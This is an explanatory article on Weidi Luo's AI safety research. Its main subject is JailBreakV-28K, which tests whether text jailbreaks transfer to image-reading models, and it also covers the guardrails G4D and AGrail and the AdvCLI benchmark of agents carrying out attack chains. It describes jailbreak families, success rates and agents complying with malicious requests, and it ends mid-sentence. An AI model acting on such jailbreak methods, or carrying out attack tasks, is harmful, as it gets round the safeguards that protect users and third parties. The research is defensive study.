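# Weidi Luo's research on jailbreak transfer and privacy in multimodal language models

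## Weidi Luo's career and the background to the research

Weidi Luo is an AI safety researcher and a PhD student at the University of Georgia. Luo's best-known work is *JailBreakV-28K*, a 2024 benchmark in which Luo, Ma and colleagues tested attacks designed for text-only language models on models that also read images. Many of the attacks still worked. The benchmark won a second prize in the Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition in 2025. Luo has since worked on defences, on the misuse of software agents and on privacy, including a 2026 study of how well models infer where a photo was taken. Almost all of this research was done with co-authors.

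### Why a text attack might work on a model that reads images

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A multimodal large language model (MLLM) can also answer questions about pictures. An MLLM usually has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a few hundred vectors (lists of numbers). A connector, often a small neural network, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, called the text backbone, then processes the converted picture and the user's words as one sequence and writes the answer.

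In symbols, suppose the encoder produces vectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$, the connector is a function $g$, and the user's words are $t_1,\dots,t_m$. The backbone draws each new token $y_j$ from the distribution

$$p(y_j \mid g(v_1),\dots,g(v_k),\,t_1,\dots,t_m,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}).$$

Take the picture away and what remains is an ordinary language model.

After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers therefore train it further on examples of refusals and ratings of its answers, until it declines requests for help with things like weapons or fraud. This safety training makes harmful answers unlikely but does not reliably remove the knowledge behind them.

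A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give an answer that its safety training should prevent. Some attackers place the request in a fictional story, some run an algorithm that searches for an effective string of characters, and others disguise the request as something innocent or translate it into a language that was rare in the training data. Several defences try to recover the harmful request because the input still contains it.

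A jailbreak transfers when it was made for one model but also works on another. An MLLM is a natural place to look for transfer because it processes a jailbreak's text with a backbone that began as a text-only model. Hao, Hooi and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models* that vision-language models inherit safety measures from their underlying language models. If the refusals carry over, the gaps in them plausibly do too.

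That argument doesn't settle how much transfers, which has to be measured. Builders often adjust the backbone's weights while training it to use images, which could weaken the inherited refusals or stop an attack tuned to the old weights from working. The image also changes the context in which the model processes the attack.

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs whose answers a judge marks as harmful. If researchers send 200 jailbreaks to a model and the judge marks 50 of the answers as harmful, the ASR is 25%. The judge is often another language model, and its mistakes distort the ASR. If 10 of those 50 answers were harmless and the judge missed no harmful ones, the true figure would be 20%. The choice of inputs matters as much. A set containing only attacks that have already succeeded against some model will give a higher ASR than a fresh sample,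 so two papers' percentages are rarely comparable unless they share both the inputs and the judge.

### From Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University to Georgia

Luo reports starting a degree in information and computing science at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in Suzhou, China, in 2020, and transferring to Ohio State University in 2022 to study computer and information science, with graduation due in mid-2025. Luo's early research was unrelated to safety. In Suzhou, Luo worked on computer vision, including classifying cell images. At Ohio State, Luo joined the group of Yu Su, who works on language processing, and helped to identify animal species in camera-trap photographs by linking them to a graph of background facts.

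Luo turned to safety research in December 2023, with an internship in Chaowei Xiao's lab at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. According to Luo's CV, the work involved building the data for JailBreakV-28K, running jailbreak attacks on a range of language models and testing whether the attacks transferred to MLLMs. Luo therefore worked on the benchmark as an undergraduate. The paper lists Luo at Ohio State and the four other authors at Wisconsin–Madison, and credits Luo, Siyuan Ma and Xiaogeng Liu with equal contributions. The internship also led to Visual-RolePlay, an attack on MLLMs that uses images of role-playing characters, with Ma as first-listed author.

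Xiao has since moved to Johns Hopkins University, after two years at Wisconsin–Madison, and has continued to work with Luo. The *People* page of SaFoLab, Xiao's research group, lists Luo as a PhD student at the University of Georgia, advised jointly by Xiao and Zhen Xiang (spelled "Zheng" on the page). The location study, an ICLR 2026 paper, also lists Luo's affiliation as Georgia.

In November 2025, the computer science bibliography dblp's page for Weidi Luo listed ten distinct works, counting a preprint and its published version as one. All ten have co-authors. Luo is the first-listed author of five, all about safety or privacy. These are JailBreakV-28K, the location study, a defence against jailbreaks, a guardrail for agents and a benchmark of agent misuse.

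### G4D: a defence that looks things up

The jailbreak defence, Guide for Defense (G4D), came out of an internship at the International Digital Economy Academy, and Luo and He Cao contributed equally to the work. In *Dynamic Guided and Domain Applicable Safeguards for Enhanced Security*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2024) address two opposite failures. A model may help with a dangerous chemical because it doesn't connect the name with the danger, and a model with overly strict defences may refuse to explain how to make carbon dioxide. G4D passes the user's question through three LLM agents before it reaches the target model. An intention detector summarises what the user wants, identifies the key substances or other entities, and retrieves the top matching Wikipedia entry. If the detector flags the question as unsafe, a paraphraser rewords it to break up any adversarial phrasing. A safety analyser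 then combines the intention with the retrieved facts and writes advice on how to respond. The target model receives the question together with this analysis and needs no retraining.

The chemistry and biology test used one set of questions about 150 hazardous substances and another about 60 harmless ones. GPT-4o-mini gave detailed synthesis steps for 45.3% of the hazardous set without a defence and for none of it with G4D. For Vicuna-13B, an older open model, the figure fell from 53.3% to 1.3%. Two simpler defences also reached zero on GPT-4o-mini, but they did so by refusing nearly everything. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, GPT-4o-mini's answers to the harmless questions scored 4.80 with no defence, 4.45 with G4D, and 1.62 and 1.02 with the two simpler defences.

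G4D was less effective against general jailbreaks. On Vicuna, one family of attacks still succeeded 35.8% of the time, down from 94.3%. Another succeeded 31.3% of the time against G4D, compared with 9.4% against a defence that only analyses intentions. Removing the written advice raised Vicuna's attack success rate on the hazardous substances from 1.3% to 36.0%, and removing the retrieved facts raised it to 10.0%. The headline result is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4o-mini served as the target, all three agents and the judge of the chemistry answers. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval adds delay and that relying on an encyclopedia anyone can edit is risky.

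### AGrail: a guardrail that edits its own checks

An agent is a language model that acts through software, such as by running commands or clicking on web pages. A harmless-looking command can do damage in the wrong place, so checking the agent's text for harmful content is not enough. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AGrail*, give the example of moving a file into a folder that already has a file of the same name, which destroys the existing file. AGrail takes in the user's request, the agent's proposed action, a description of the agent, a set of safety criteria and, when available, observations of the environment. It then allows or blocks the action.

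The system uses two copies of one LLM, an Analyzer and an Executor. The Analyzer retrieves the safety checks stored in memory for similar actions, then revises them, merges duplicates and adds new ones. The Executor carries out each check by reasoning or by calling a tool, such as one that looks for an existing file, and deletes checks that are redundant, mistaken or likely to block legitimate work. The remaining checks go back into memory for next time. The stated goal is a memory $m$ that comes as close as possible to an ideal set of checks $\Omega^*$. Nobody can observe $\Omega^*$ in real use, so the system cannot calculate how close its memory is as it runs. In a small experiment with an ideal set fixed in advance and a memory filled with irrelevant checks, the memory moved toward the ideal set and settled after about four rounds on the same action.

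The paper introduces Safe-OS, a set of normal and harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer, to test the guardrail. Running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AGrail missed none of the prompt injections (instructions planted in material the agent reads), 3.8% of direct sabotage attempts and 5% of attacks that were harmful only because of the agent's environment. It allowed 95.6% of normal actions. The same model, simply prompted to look for risks, caught all the sabotage but allowed only half of the normal actions. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, blocked no normal actions but missed every prompt injection.

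The results outside Safe-OS were more mixed. AGrail still missed 28% of one type of attack hidden in web pages, and it came second to simpler methods on tests with explicit rules for the agent. It also depends on a strong model. With GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy on one test averaged 72.8% and varied by about eight points with the order of the cases, while with Claude it stayed near 99%. This sensitivity to order is a weakness in a system meant to learn during use, when nobody controls the order.

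By 2026 researchers were increasingly training guardrails for the task, which Luo and colleagues had left to future work. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite adaptive safety checks like AGrail's as earlier work, but they do not include AGrail among the eight safety monitors they compare, so the paper has no AGrail score to compare with those of newer systems. Their results do support one of AGrail's findings. Llama Guard 3 failed to intervene before the harm in 47.0% of their unsafe agent runs, which suggests that filters built for text are poorly suited to actions.

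### AdvCLI: misuse of command-line agents

AdvCLI measures what people could do with agents that control a computer through typed commands. It assumes that the attacker is already inside an organisation and gives the agent direct instructions. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first presented it as AdvCUA in *Code Agent Can Be an End-to-End System Hacker*. Its 140 tasks include 40 plain malicious requests, 74 that add some knowledge of a specific attack technique, and 26 that require a chain of steps from first foothold to final damage. The techniques come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers have used. Each agent works in an isolated imitation of a company network with three machines.

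The authors separate willingness from success. A bypass success rate counts the tasks that the agent attempts instead of refusing, and the ASR counts those it completes. Because a real attacker can try again, they define both over $n$ attempts:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}n=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p\in D}\;\max_{1\le i\le n} s_i(p),$$

where $D$ is the set of tasks and $s_i(p)$ is 1 if attempt $i$ at task $p$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that completes 3 of 10 tasks on the first attempt, and 5 of them at least once in five attempts, has an ASR@1 of 30% and an ASR@5 of 50%.

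The 2025 version covered five agents and eight underlying models. On the tasks with technique knowledge, the command-line version of the coding tool Cursor had the highest average attack success rate, 69.59%. A basic agent built on ReAct, a method that alternates between reasoning and acting, reached 52.29%, and Cursor's editor version reached 51.66%. On the full chains, the editor version had the highest rate at 34.62%, equivalent to nine of the 26 chains, followed by Cursor's command-line version at 26.93% and the ReAct agent at 23.37%. In many cases the agents needed no jailbreak, which differs from the failure in JailBreakV-28K, where the attack gets around a refusal.

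The later version, *Your Harness is Not Secure* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), extends the test to seven agents, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, and nine models. The researchers again found that agents often went ahead with a request instead of refusing, especially when it included knowledge of attack techniques.

AdvCLI also replaces the language-model judge with fixed programs that check whether the intended effect occurred on the machines. Luo and colleagues call language-model judges inconsistent and unreliable, a criticism that also applies to JailBreakV-28K, which used Llama Guard to mark answers. For a group of tasks whose effects the sandbox blocks, the programs instead look for characteristic commands or code in the agent's output. A "success" on those tasks means that the agent produced the right attack, though it might not have worked on a real machine.

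## How JailBreakV-28K was built and what it found

JailBreakV-28K contains 28,000 test cases, each pairing text with an image. In 20,000, the attack is in the text and uses a method that researchers or ordinary users had developed against text-only models. The other 8,000 rely on the image. Luo and colleagues ran the cases on ten MLLMs and used Llama Guard to judge the answers.

### The harmful queries

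Every case starts from RedTeam-2K, 2,000 harmful queries assembled by the same authors. They first wrote 16 safety policies, based on the usage rules of OpenAI and Meta's Llama 2 and the labels in earlier datasets. The policies cover malware, fraud and child abuse, but also milder topics such as health consultation and political campaigning. Giving medical advice is a different kind of failure from writing malware, so a single percentage across all 16 policies is hard to interpret.

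The queries come from eight sources. Five are existing datasets, and the other three are queries that the researchers wrote by hand, reworded with GPT or generated with GPT. These three make up about 48.5% of the set. The researchers used GPT to generate more queries for policies that had few, and asked it for a mix of questions, commands and realistic situations.

Language models tend to repeat themselves when they write in bulk, so the authors added a similarity filter. A small model converts each query into a vector, and the filter compares two queries $a$ and $b$ by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

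$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the queries have little in common. A new query entered the set only if its similarity to the others stayed below a fixed maximum, which the paper does not give. The researchers repeated the cycle until hardly any new queries passed. The average similarity in RedTeam-2K is 0.12, the lowest of the eight datasets they compare. AdvBench, an earlier set of 500 queries, scores 0.33. A low score is partly to be expected after this filtering, and it is evidence that the queries are varied, not that they are harmful.

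### From 2,000 queries to 28,000 cases

The text attacks belong to three families. Template attacks leave the query unchanged and add text around it, either from one of 78 publicly shared templates or from an automated search for effective strings. Logic attacks disguise the query with indirect wording or roundabout reasoning. Persuade attacks reword the query using one of 40 persuasion techniques. JailBreakV-28K leaves out a multilingual version of the Logic attack because that version's success depends on which languages a model knows.

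Aiming these attacks at eight LLMs produced 89,940 jailbreaks. The eight were all open models, including Vicuna-7B, Qwen1.5-7B, Phi-2 and two sizes of Llama 2. The authors then tried every jailbreak on every one of the eight and gave each jailbreak $x$ what amounts to a score from 0 to 8:

$$r(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{8}h_m(x),$$

where $h_m(x)$ is 1 if Llama Guard marked model $m$'s answer as harmful and 0 if it did not. They kept the 5,000 jailbreaks with the highest scores, which is about 5.6% of the total. With only nine possible scores there must have been a great many ties, and the authors do not explain how they broke them. The survivors had an average ASR of 64.4% on the eight models, so a typical one defeated about five of them.

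Each surviving jailbreak appears in the benchmark four times, once each with a blank image, random noise, a natural photograph and a picture that an image generator made from the jailbreak's keywords. The 20,000 text cases therefore contain only 5,000 different texts.

Luo and colleagues used two published attacks for the 8,000 image cases. FigStep puts the request into the picture as written words. The query-relevant attack uses a picture related to the request, which can be a generated picture, a picture of text, or the two combined. Luo and colleagues do not describe testing these cases and keeping only the successful ones. They discuss research on attacks that make small, calculated changes to an image's pixels, but they did not include such attacks.

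### Results on ten models

The ten MLLMs date from 2023 and 2024 and have between 3 and 13 billion parameters, so the results describe that generation of open models, not current ones. The average ASR was 44%. The table gives each model's ASR in percent. The text and image columns show averages over the four types of case in each group, and the "backbone alone" column shows the ASR for the same 5,000 jailbreaks with no image.

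| Model | Text backbone | Backbone alone | Text cases | Image cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna-7B | 92.7 | 61.4 | 10.4 | 46.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Vicuna-13B | 84.0 | 65.6 | 11.6 | 50.1 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | Vicuna-7B | 92.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 26.0 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | Vicuna-13B | 84.0 | 55.5 | 19.3 | 45.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen-7B | 38.6 | 41.2 | 14.7 | 33.7 |
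| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | LLaMA-7B | 80.5 | 68.1 | 9.2 | 51.2 |
| OmniLMM-12B | Zephyr-7B | 74.8 | 75.3 | 15.2 | 58.1 |
| InfiMM-Zephyr-7B | Zephyr-7B | 74.8 | 70.8 | 8.2 | 52.9 |
| InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B | InternLM2-7B | 59.7 | 50.5 | 10.5 | 39.1 |
| Bunny-v1 | Phi-2 | 50.6 | 47.6 | 14.0 | 38.0 |

The highest success rate for any image attack on any model was 30.0%, for Qwen-VL-Chat on pictures that combined a generated image with text. Averaged over the ten models, that combination succeeded 19.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% for FigStep and 6.5% for the generated image without the text.

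The totals depend heavily on the mixture of cases. LLaVA-1.5-7B averages 61.4% on the text cases and 10.4% on the image cases, and there are 20 text cases for every 8 image cases:

$$\frac{20\times 61.4+8\times 10.4}{28}\approx 46.8\%.$$

If the proportions were reversed, the same model's average would be about 25%. The 44% average therefore mostly measures the success of the text attacks and doesn't estimate the chance that an arbitrary attack succeeds.

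Luo and colleagues state that the text attacks averaged 50.5%, but their model-by-model results average 56.5%. Combined with the image average of 13.1%, the higher figure gives the reported overall result of 44%, whereas 50.5% would give just under 40%, so 56.5% must be correct if the overall result is. InternLM-XComposer2's average is exactly 50.5%, so the discrepancy may be a copying error.

JailBreakV-28K also does not report an ASR for the 2,000 plain queries with no attack. Some of these models might have answered some of them anyway, and there is no way to subtract those answers from the results.

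### How little the picture mattered

The text attacks worked about equally well whatever picture came with them. Their average ASR was 54.3% with natural photographs, 56.8% with noise, 57.3% with blank images and 57.6% with generated pictures. Qwen-VL-Chat had the widest gap of any model, 8.8 points between natural photographs and blank images. Luo and colleagues conclude that the text determines whether these attacks succeed and that the picture contributes very little.

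That conclusion is well supported for Template attacks, which dominate the averages. The dataset's public card does not list how many jailbreaks belong to each family, but the published percentages suggest the counts. In the tests on text-only models, every Logic rate is a multiple of 1/74 and every Persuade rate is a multiple of 1/342. If there are 74 Logic and 342 Persuade jailbreaks, the other 4,584, or about 92%, are Template attacks. These counts also reproduce the published totals. For Baichuan-7B, weighting the rates of 40.1% for Template, 49.4% for Persuade and 63.5% for Logic by these counts gives 41.1%, the published total.

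The image made more difference to the Persuade attacks. On InstructBLIP-7B, they succeeded 32.7% of the time with natural photographs and 53.5% with noise. On the larger InstructBLIP, their success rate ranged from 36.3% with natural photographs to 56.7% with blank images. JailBreakV-28K summarises the variation with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which averages 9% but is roughly 20% for Persuade attacks on InstructBLIP-7B. These two models are the clearest exceptions, but they show that the finding that the image doesn't matter applies more to one family of attack than to text jailbreaks in general.

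The benchmark's heavy reliance on templates also makes it less varied. RedTeam-2K's queries differ a lot from one another, but many of the 5,000 jailbreaks probably share the same surrounding text. A developer who trained a model to recognise a few dozen common templates could lower the model's score considerably without making it much safer against other attacks.

### How much the models inherit from their backbones

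Luo and colleagues argue that MLLMs inherit the vulnerabilities of their text backbones. They ran the 5,000 jailbreaks on seven text-only models and got an average ASR of 68.7%. The MLLMs' ASR of 56.5% is lower but still high, so a large part of the vulnerability carries over.

How much of a backbone's vulnerability carries over varies widely, though. Vicuna-7B alone gave harmful answers to 92.7% of the jailbreaks, while LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, which both use it as a backbone, have ASRs of about 61% and 29%. OmniLMM-12B, by contrast, has almost the same ASR as its backbone, Zephyr-7B.

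Comparing two averages doesn't show whether the same jailbreaks worked on both models, which is what inheritance would mean. The authors do not report that overlap, but the averages put limits on it. Let $b$ be the share of jailbreaks that defeat the backbone and $m$ the share that defeat the MLLM. Among the jailbreaks that defeat the backbone, the share that also defeat the MLLM, written $t$, must satisfy

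$$\frac{b+m-1}{b}\;\le\; t\;\le\;\min\!\left(1,\frac{m}{b}\right).$$

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this puts $t$ between 58% and 66%. For InstructBLIP-7B, it is between 24% and 31%, so at least two thirds of the jailbreaks that worked on Vicuna-7B failed on a model that contains it. For OmniLMM-12B, it is between 67% and 100%. The word "inherit" describes the OmniLMM-12B result reasonably well but overstates the InstructBLIP-7B result.

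Attack families also differed in how well they transferred. Persuade attacks lost the most, succeeding 91.8% of the time on Vicuna-7B but only 26% to 36% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-7B, depending on the picture. Logic attacks sometimes succeeded more often on the MLLM than on its backbone, rising from 58.1% on Phi-2 to between 69% and 80% on Bunny. The set has only 74 Logic jailbreaks, so one jailbreak changes a rate by more than a percentage point, but a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

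It is unclear whether the losses come from the extra training on images or the mere presence of a picture. The paper does not test the MLLMs without an image, which would have helped to separate the two. An MLLM may also give a short or muddled answer instead of refusing, and the ASR counts that as a failed attack too. Some of the comparisons are also inexact, because the paper lists Qwen-7B and LLaMA-7B as backbones but tests Qwen1.5-7B and Llama 2 7B, and it does not specify which version of Vicuna InstructBLIP uses.

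### Comparing selected text attacks with unselected image attacks

Luo and colleagues also conclude that text attacks are more effective than image attacks, but this is the claim their method supports least. They chose the text jailbreaks, the top 5.6% of a much larger pool, because these had already worked on several models. The paper describes no such selection for the image cases.

Suppose, for example, that 10 jailbreaks out of 100 work on a new model 60% of the time and the other 90 work 10% of the time. A researcher who tests all 100 will find an ASR of 15%, while one who tests only the best ten, already identified using other models, will find 60% with the same attack method. The paper does not report the ASR of the full 89,940, so the size of this effect in JailBreakV-28K is unknown.

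The judge adds to the problem because JailBreakV-28K used Llama Guard both to select jailbreaks for the benchmark and to determine which ones succeeded. If Llama Guard tends to mark a certain kind of harmless answer as harmful, jailbreaks that produce such answers were more likely to pass the filter, and the same mistake then raised their score in the final test.

There is good evidence that the selected jailbreaks work on models that weren't used to select them. Four of the models used in the filter, Vicuna-7B, Llama 2 7B, Qwen1.5-7B and Phi-2, also appear in the backbone tests. If the filter had mainly picked jailbreaks suited to those four, the jailbreaks should do worse on other models, but they don't. Vicuna-13B, Zephyr-7B and InternLM2-7B played no part in the filtering, and their ASRs were 84.0%, 74.8% and 59.7%. The five MLLMs with those backbones average 63.5% on the text cases,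 compared with 49.5% for the other five. Vicuna-13B isn't a fully independent test, though, because it is a larger relative of a model in the filter.

The main finding still holds, because an attacker can also try thousands of jailbreaks on free text-only models and keep the best, and the benchmark shows that this would have worked on most of the ten MLLMs. But it doesn't show that text is a more dangerous channel than images, because it compares the best of a large pool of text attacks with two image attacks that had no selection, and it leaves out pixel-level attacks entirely. Even in this comparison, the gap is not always large. InstructBLIP-7B's ASR was between 27% and 32% on the text cases and above 20% on three of the four types of image case.

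A fairer test would run a random sample of the original 89,940 jailbreaks alongside the image cases. Alternatively, researchers could generate many image attacks, keep the ones that defeat the most models in one group of MLLMs, and test both kinds of attack on a different group.

### The policy rankings and other errors

JailBreakV-28K reports that the models were weakest on malware, with an average ASR of 57.9%, and on economic harm, with 53.1%. These averages contain an error, because the published results for OmniLMM-12B and Bunny-v1 are identical on all 16 policies. The results cannot be OmniLMM's, because the highest of the 16 rates is 51.4% and its overall ASR is 58.1%. They could be Bunny's, whose overall ASR is 38.0%. Without OmniLMM, the averages are 58.6% for malware and 53.6% for economic harm, which are still the two highest.

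The filter is a bigger problem for the ranking. RedTeam-2K has roughly equal numbers of queries for each policy, but the full benchmark evidently does not. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rates for the 16 policies have an unweighted average of 38.9%, well below its overall rate of 46.8%, so the policies with high rates must contain more of the cases. If the filter removed most of a policy's text jailbreaks, the remaining cases would be mainly image cases, which succeed less often, so the policy would look safe. Health consultation, where the average ASR is about 1%, may be an example. Llama Guard may also not classify most health advice as harmful. Either way, the low rate is poor evidence that the models had learned to avoid giving harmful medical advice.

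The leaderboard on the project page has errors of its own. Luo and colleagues list InstructBLIP-7B there with an ASR of 46.8% on the text attacks and 26.0% overall, which is impossible because the text attacks alone would bring the total to 33.4% even if every image attack failed. They also list InternLM-XComposer2 at 29.3% on the text attacks, while the paper reports 50.5%. The page has no correction. The paper's main results are a better source for individual models' figures, since the text and image rates there reproduce all ten totals to within a tenth of a point.

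## The SafeBench prize and how the findings have held up

The Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) published the JailBreakV-28K paper in 2024. In April 2025, JailBreakV-28K won one of five $20,000 second prizes in SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the competition attracted nearly 100 submissions, and eight winners shared $250,000. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assesses safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy its measurements are to evaluate.

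The three first prizes, of $50,000 each, recognised applicability to frontier models, relevance to current safety problems and use of large datasets. JailBreakV-28K has a large dataset, but Luo and colleagues had run it only on small open models. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the benchmark highlights the "unique challenges posed by multimodality". This slightly overstates the case, since the main finding is a weakness that multimodal models share with text-only ones.

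An older dataset of harmful queries is also called SafeBench. Gong and colleagues released it in 2023 with FigStep, an attack that writes a request into a picture. When a paper reports a model's score "on SafeBench", it is usually referring to this dataset, not the competition.

### Scores from later defences

Researchers now use JailBreakV-28K mainly to test defences. In *PRISM*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained MLLMs to respond in four steps: look for harmful intent in the user's words, describe the picture with the question in mind, consider the two together, and answer or refuse. They taught the models this format with about 6,000 examples, half of them harmless, then refined it with 10,000 pairs of better and worse reasoning steps.

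The table gives their results for this defence and three earlier ones. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates in percent. MIS-Hard is a separate test in which the harm is clear only when several images are viewed together. The last column is a helpfulness score on ordinary tasks, where higher is better.

| Model | Defence | JailBreakV text cases | JailBreakV image cases | MIS-Hard | Helpfulness |
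|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 65.6 | 22.9 | 78.8 | 13.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | SafeRLHF-V | 64.6 | 20.0 | 72.5 | 19.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | SPA-VL | 5.6 | 2.4 | 23.6 | 20.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VLGuard | 48.8 | 0.03 | 28.1 | 12.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | PRISM | 2.9 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | None | 15.7 | 20.2 | 78.0 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | SafeRLHF-V | 3.1 | 4.3 | 70.3 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | SPA-VL | 2.0 | 5.1 | 30.1 | 46.8 |
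| Qwen2-VL | VLGuard | 1.7 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | PRISM | 1.5 | 0.07 | 11.3 | 48.9 |

Xiao is the last-listed author of both PRISM and JailBreakV-28K, so PRISM's use of the benchmark is not independent. On undefended Qwen2-VL, the image cases succeeded more often than the text cases, the reverse of the original result. The same model gave harmful answers to 78% of MIS-Hard, so a low JailBreakV score is weak evidence that a model is safe in general. The benchmark contains only requests that a model should refuse, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. VLGuard comes close to that on Qwen2-VL, but it lowers the model's helpfulness score by about two thirds.

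Luo and colleagues did not report how often models gave harmful answers to the plain queries. An independent group, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), measured this in *VLSBench*, using a small official subset of JailBreakV-28K with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 40.7% of the plain queries and 57.2% of the jailbreaks. The rates were 30.7% and 62.2% for the 13B version, and 7.1% and 15.7% for Qwen2-VL. The jailbreaks added only about 16 points for the smaller LLaVA, which often complied without them.

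### Whether the 2024 prompts still separate strong models

Qwen2-VL dates from 2024, so the evidence for newer models is indirect. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models out of 100 on their resistance to text jailbreaks. On a set of direct jailbreaks, the scores were 99.5 for Claude 4.5, 99.1 for Grok 4.1, 98.8 for GPT-5 and 94.9 for Gemini 3. They fell to 96 for Claude, 38 for Grok, 75 for GPT-5 and 20 for Gemini against PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting the request until it works.

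Strong models therefore still differ a great deal, but tests with direct jailbreaks barely show the differences. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found a similar split among later models. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning those that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. They found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For the first two models, expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many as random search.

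JailBreakV-28K's text cases are fixed, mostly template-based and several years old, so their success rate against most of these models would probably be near zero. They remain useful as a minimum check, since a new model that fails them has a serious problem. The method used to build the set may stay useful for longer than the prompts. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues propose generating a pool of jailbreaks with existing attacks and using a few development models to select the effective ones, much as Luo and colleagues did. They expect the resulting set to be regenerated as models change. On their view, selecting jailbreaks that already work is a sensible way to build a demanding test.

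### Text attacks against image attacks

Luo and colleagues selected only the text attacks in this way, so their comparison with image attacks was uneven. Other groups have compared the two differently.

In *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) built attacks on one open model and tried them on others, using 1,445 harmful questions and Llama Guard as the main judge. AutoDAN, a text attack that evolves a readable jailbreak, raised the success rate on Vicuna-7B from 11.0% to 45.7% when built on a different model. Images with pixels optimised on MiniGPT-4 transferred badly. On LLaVA-1.5, the two methods used to make them had success rates of 15.8% and 17.1%, slightly below the 17.9% for the questions with no attack. FigStep, which doesn't need a source model, reached 25.9% on LLaVA-1.5 and raised the rate on another model, Fuyu, from 8.7% to 34.9%. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's image-reading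 model, gave harmful answers to at most 0.07% of the questions under any image attack.

Chen and colleagues ran the text attacks on text-only models and the image attacks on MLLMs, so the comparison isn't direct. The finding that optimised images transfer poorly has firmer support. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) covers more than 40 models and reports great difficulty in making one image work across them. The partial successes came between closely related models, such as a model and a further-trained version of it. Luo and colleagues were studying transfer, so their decision to leave out pixel-level attacks seems reasonable. The result is less reassuring for open models, because an attacker can optimise an image directly against them.

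Even the ranking of image attacks depends on the judge. In *MMJ-Bench*, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran six attacks on six MLLMs and scored every answer with two judges. GPT-4 gave the highest success rate, 54.1%, to Hades, which combines a generated picture, written words and pixel changes. The classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, gave Hades 26.4% and ranked an attack that only changes pixels first at 42.1%. Weng and colleagues suggest that models often describe a harmful picture without answering the request, and that only GPT-4 counts this as a success.

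They also warn that a low attack success rate can reflect a model's weak visual ability. InstructBLIP resisted FigStep partly because it only repeated the words in the image. Two versions of InstructBLIP are among the ten models in JailBreakV-28K, so some of the benchmark's low scores for image attacks may come from models that couldn't follow the attack.

Two studies from 2026 come closer to a fair test. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) started with 363 scenarios that experienced testers had written in both a text-only and a text-plus-image version, with the same strategy in each. Human raters judged the answers from four models. In English, the text versions succeeded 28.8% of the time and the image versions 26.7%. Pixtral Large accounted for most of the difference, at 55.4% for text and 45.5% for images, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Qwen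 Omni each differed by less than two points. The threshold for success was low, since it included any answer rated even mildly harmful. In 211 of the image versions, the typed text was harmful and the picture harmless, which makes similar results for the two versions more likely.

*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the text and image channels more cleanly. It gave 16 models the same instructions either as typed text or as words inside an image, using harm categories drawn partly from JailBreakV-28K. Typed instructions succeeded 50.7% of the time and those in images 40.6%. Excluding cases where the model misunderstood the input narrowed the gap only slightly, to 50.9% against 42.3%. The gap for individual models ranged from under one percentage point to about 50.

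Text seems to have an average advantage of about ten points or less in these matched tests. The gap in JailBreakV-28K is 43 points, and much of that probably comes from how Luo and colleagues chose the attacks.

### Whether the picture matters

Luo and colleagues found little difference between four kinds of image, but they didn't test prompts without an image. Weng and colleagues did, using plain harmful queries. Adding a blank image raised the average attack success rate from 22.6% to 39.9%, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, and raised the rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 29% to 59%. The blank image was also more effective than FigStep, which had a success rate of 25.1%. So for models of that generation, adding an image could greatly increase the success rate even if the image's content made little difference.

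The effect is much smaller in Wang and colleagues' results. A blank image added 2.2 points compared with no image, while noise and nature photographs each added less than one point. Pictures relevant to the request added between 8.5 and 13.0 points, and a document that appeared to authorise the request added the most. Luo and colleagues' finding holds up well for irrelevant pictures but doesn't extend to pictures that make a request look legitimate, which they did not test. The wording still mattered most, with a gap of more than 40 points between the most and least effective framings of the same request.

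Hu and colleagues make a broader criticism, that benchmarks of this kind hardly test vision at all because the text gives the harm away. They define the problem using a safety judge $J$ that classifies a text $T$ and an image $I$. Information has leaked into the text when

$$J(T,I)=J(T)=\text{unsafe},$$

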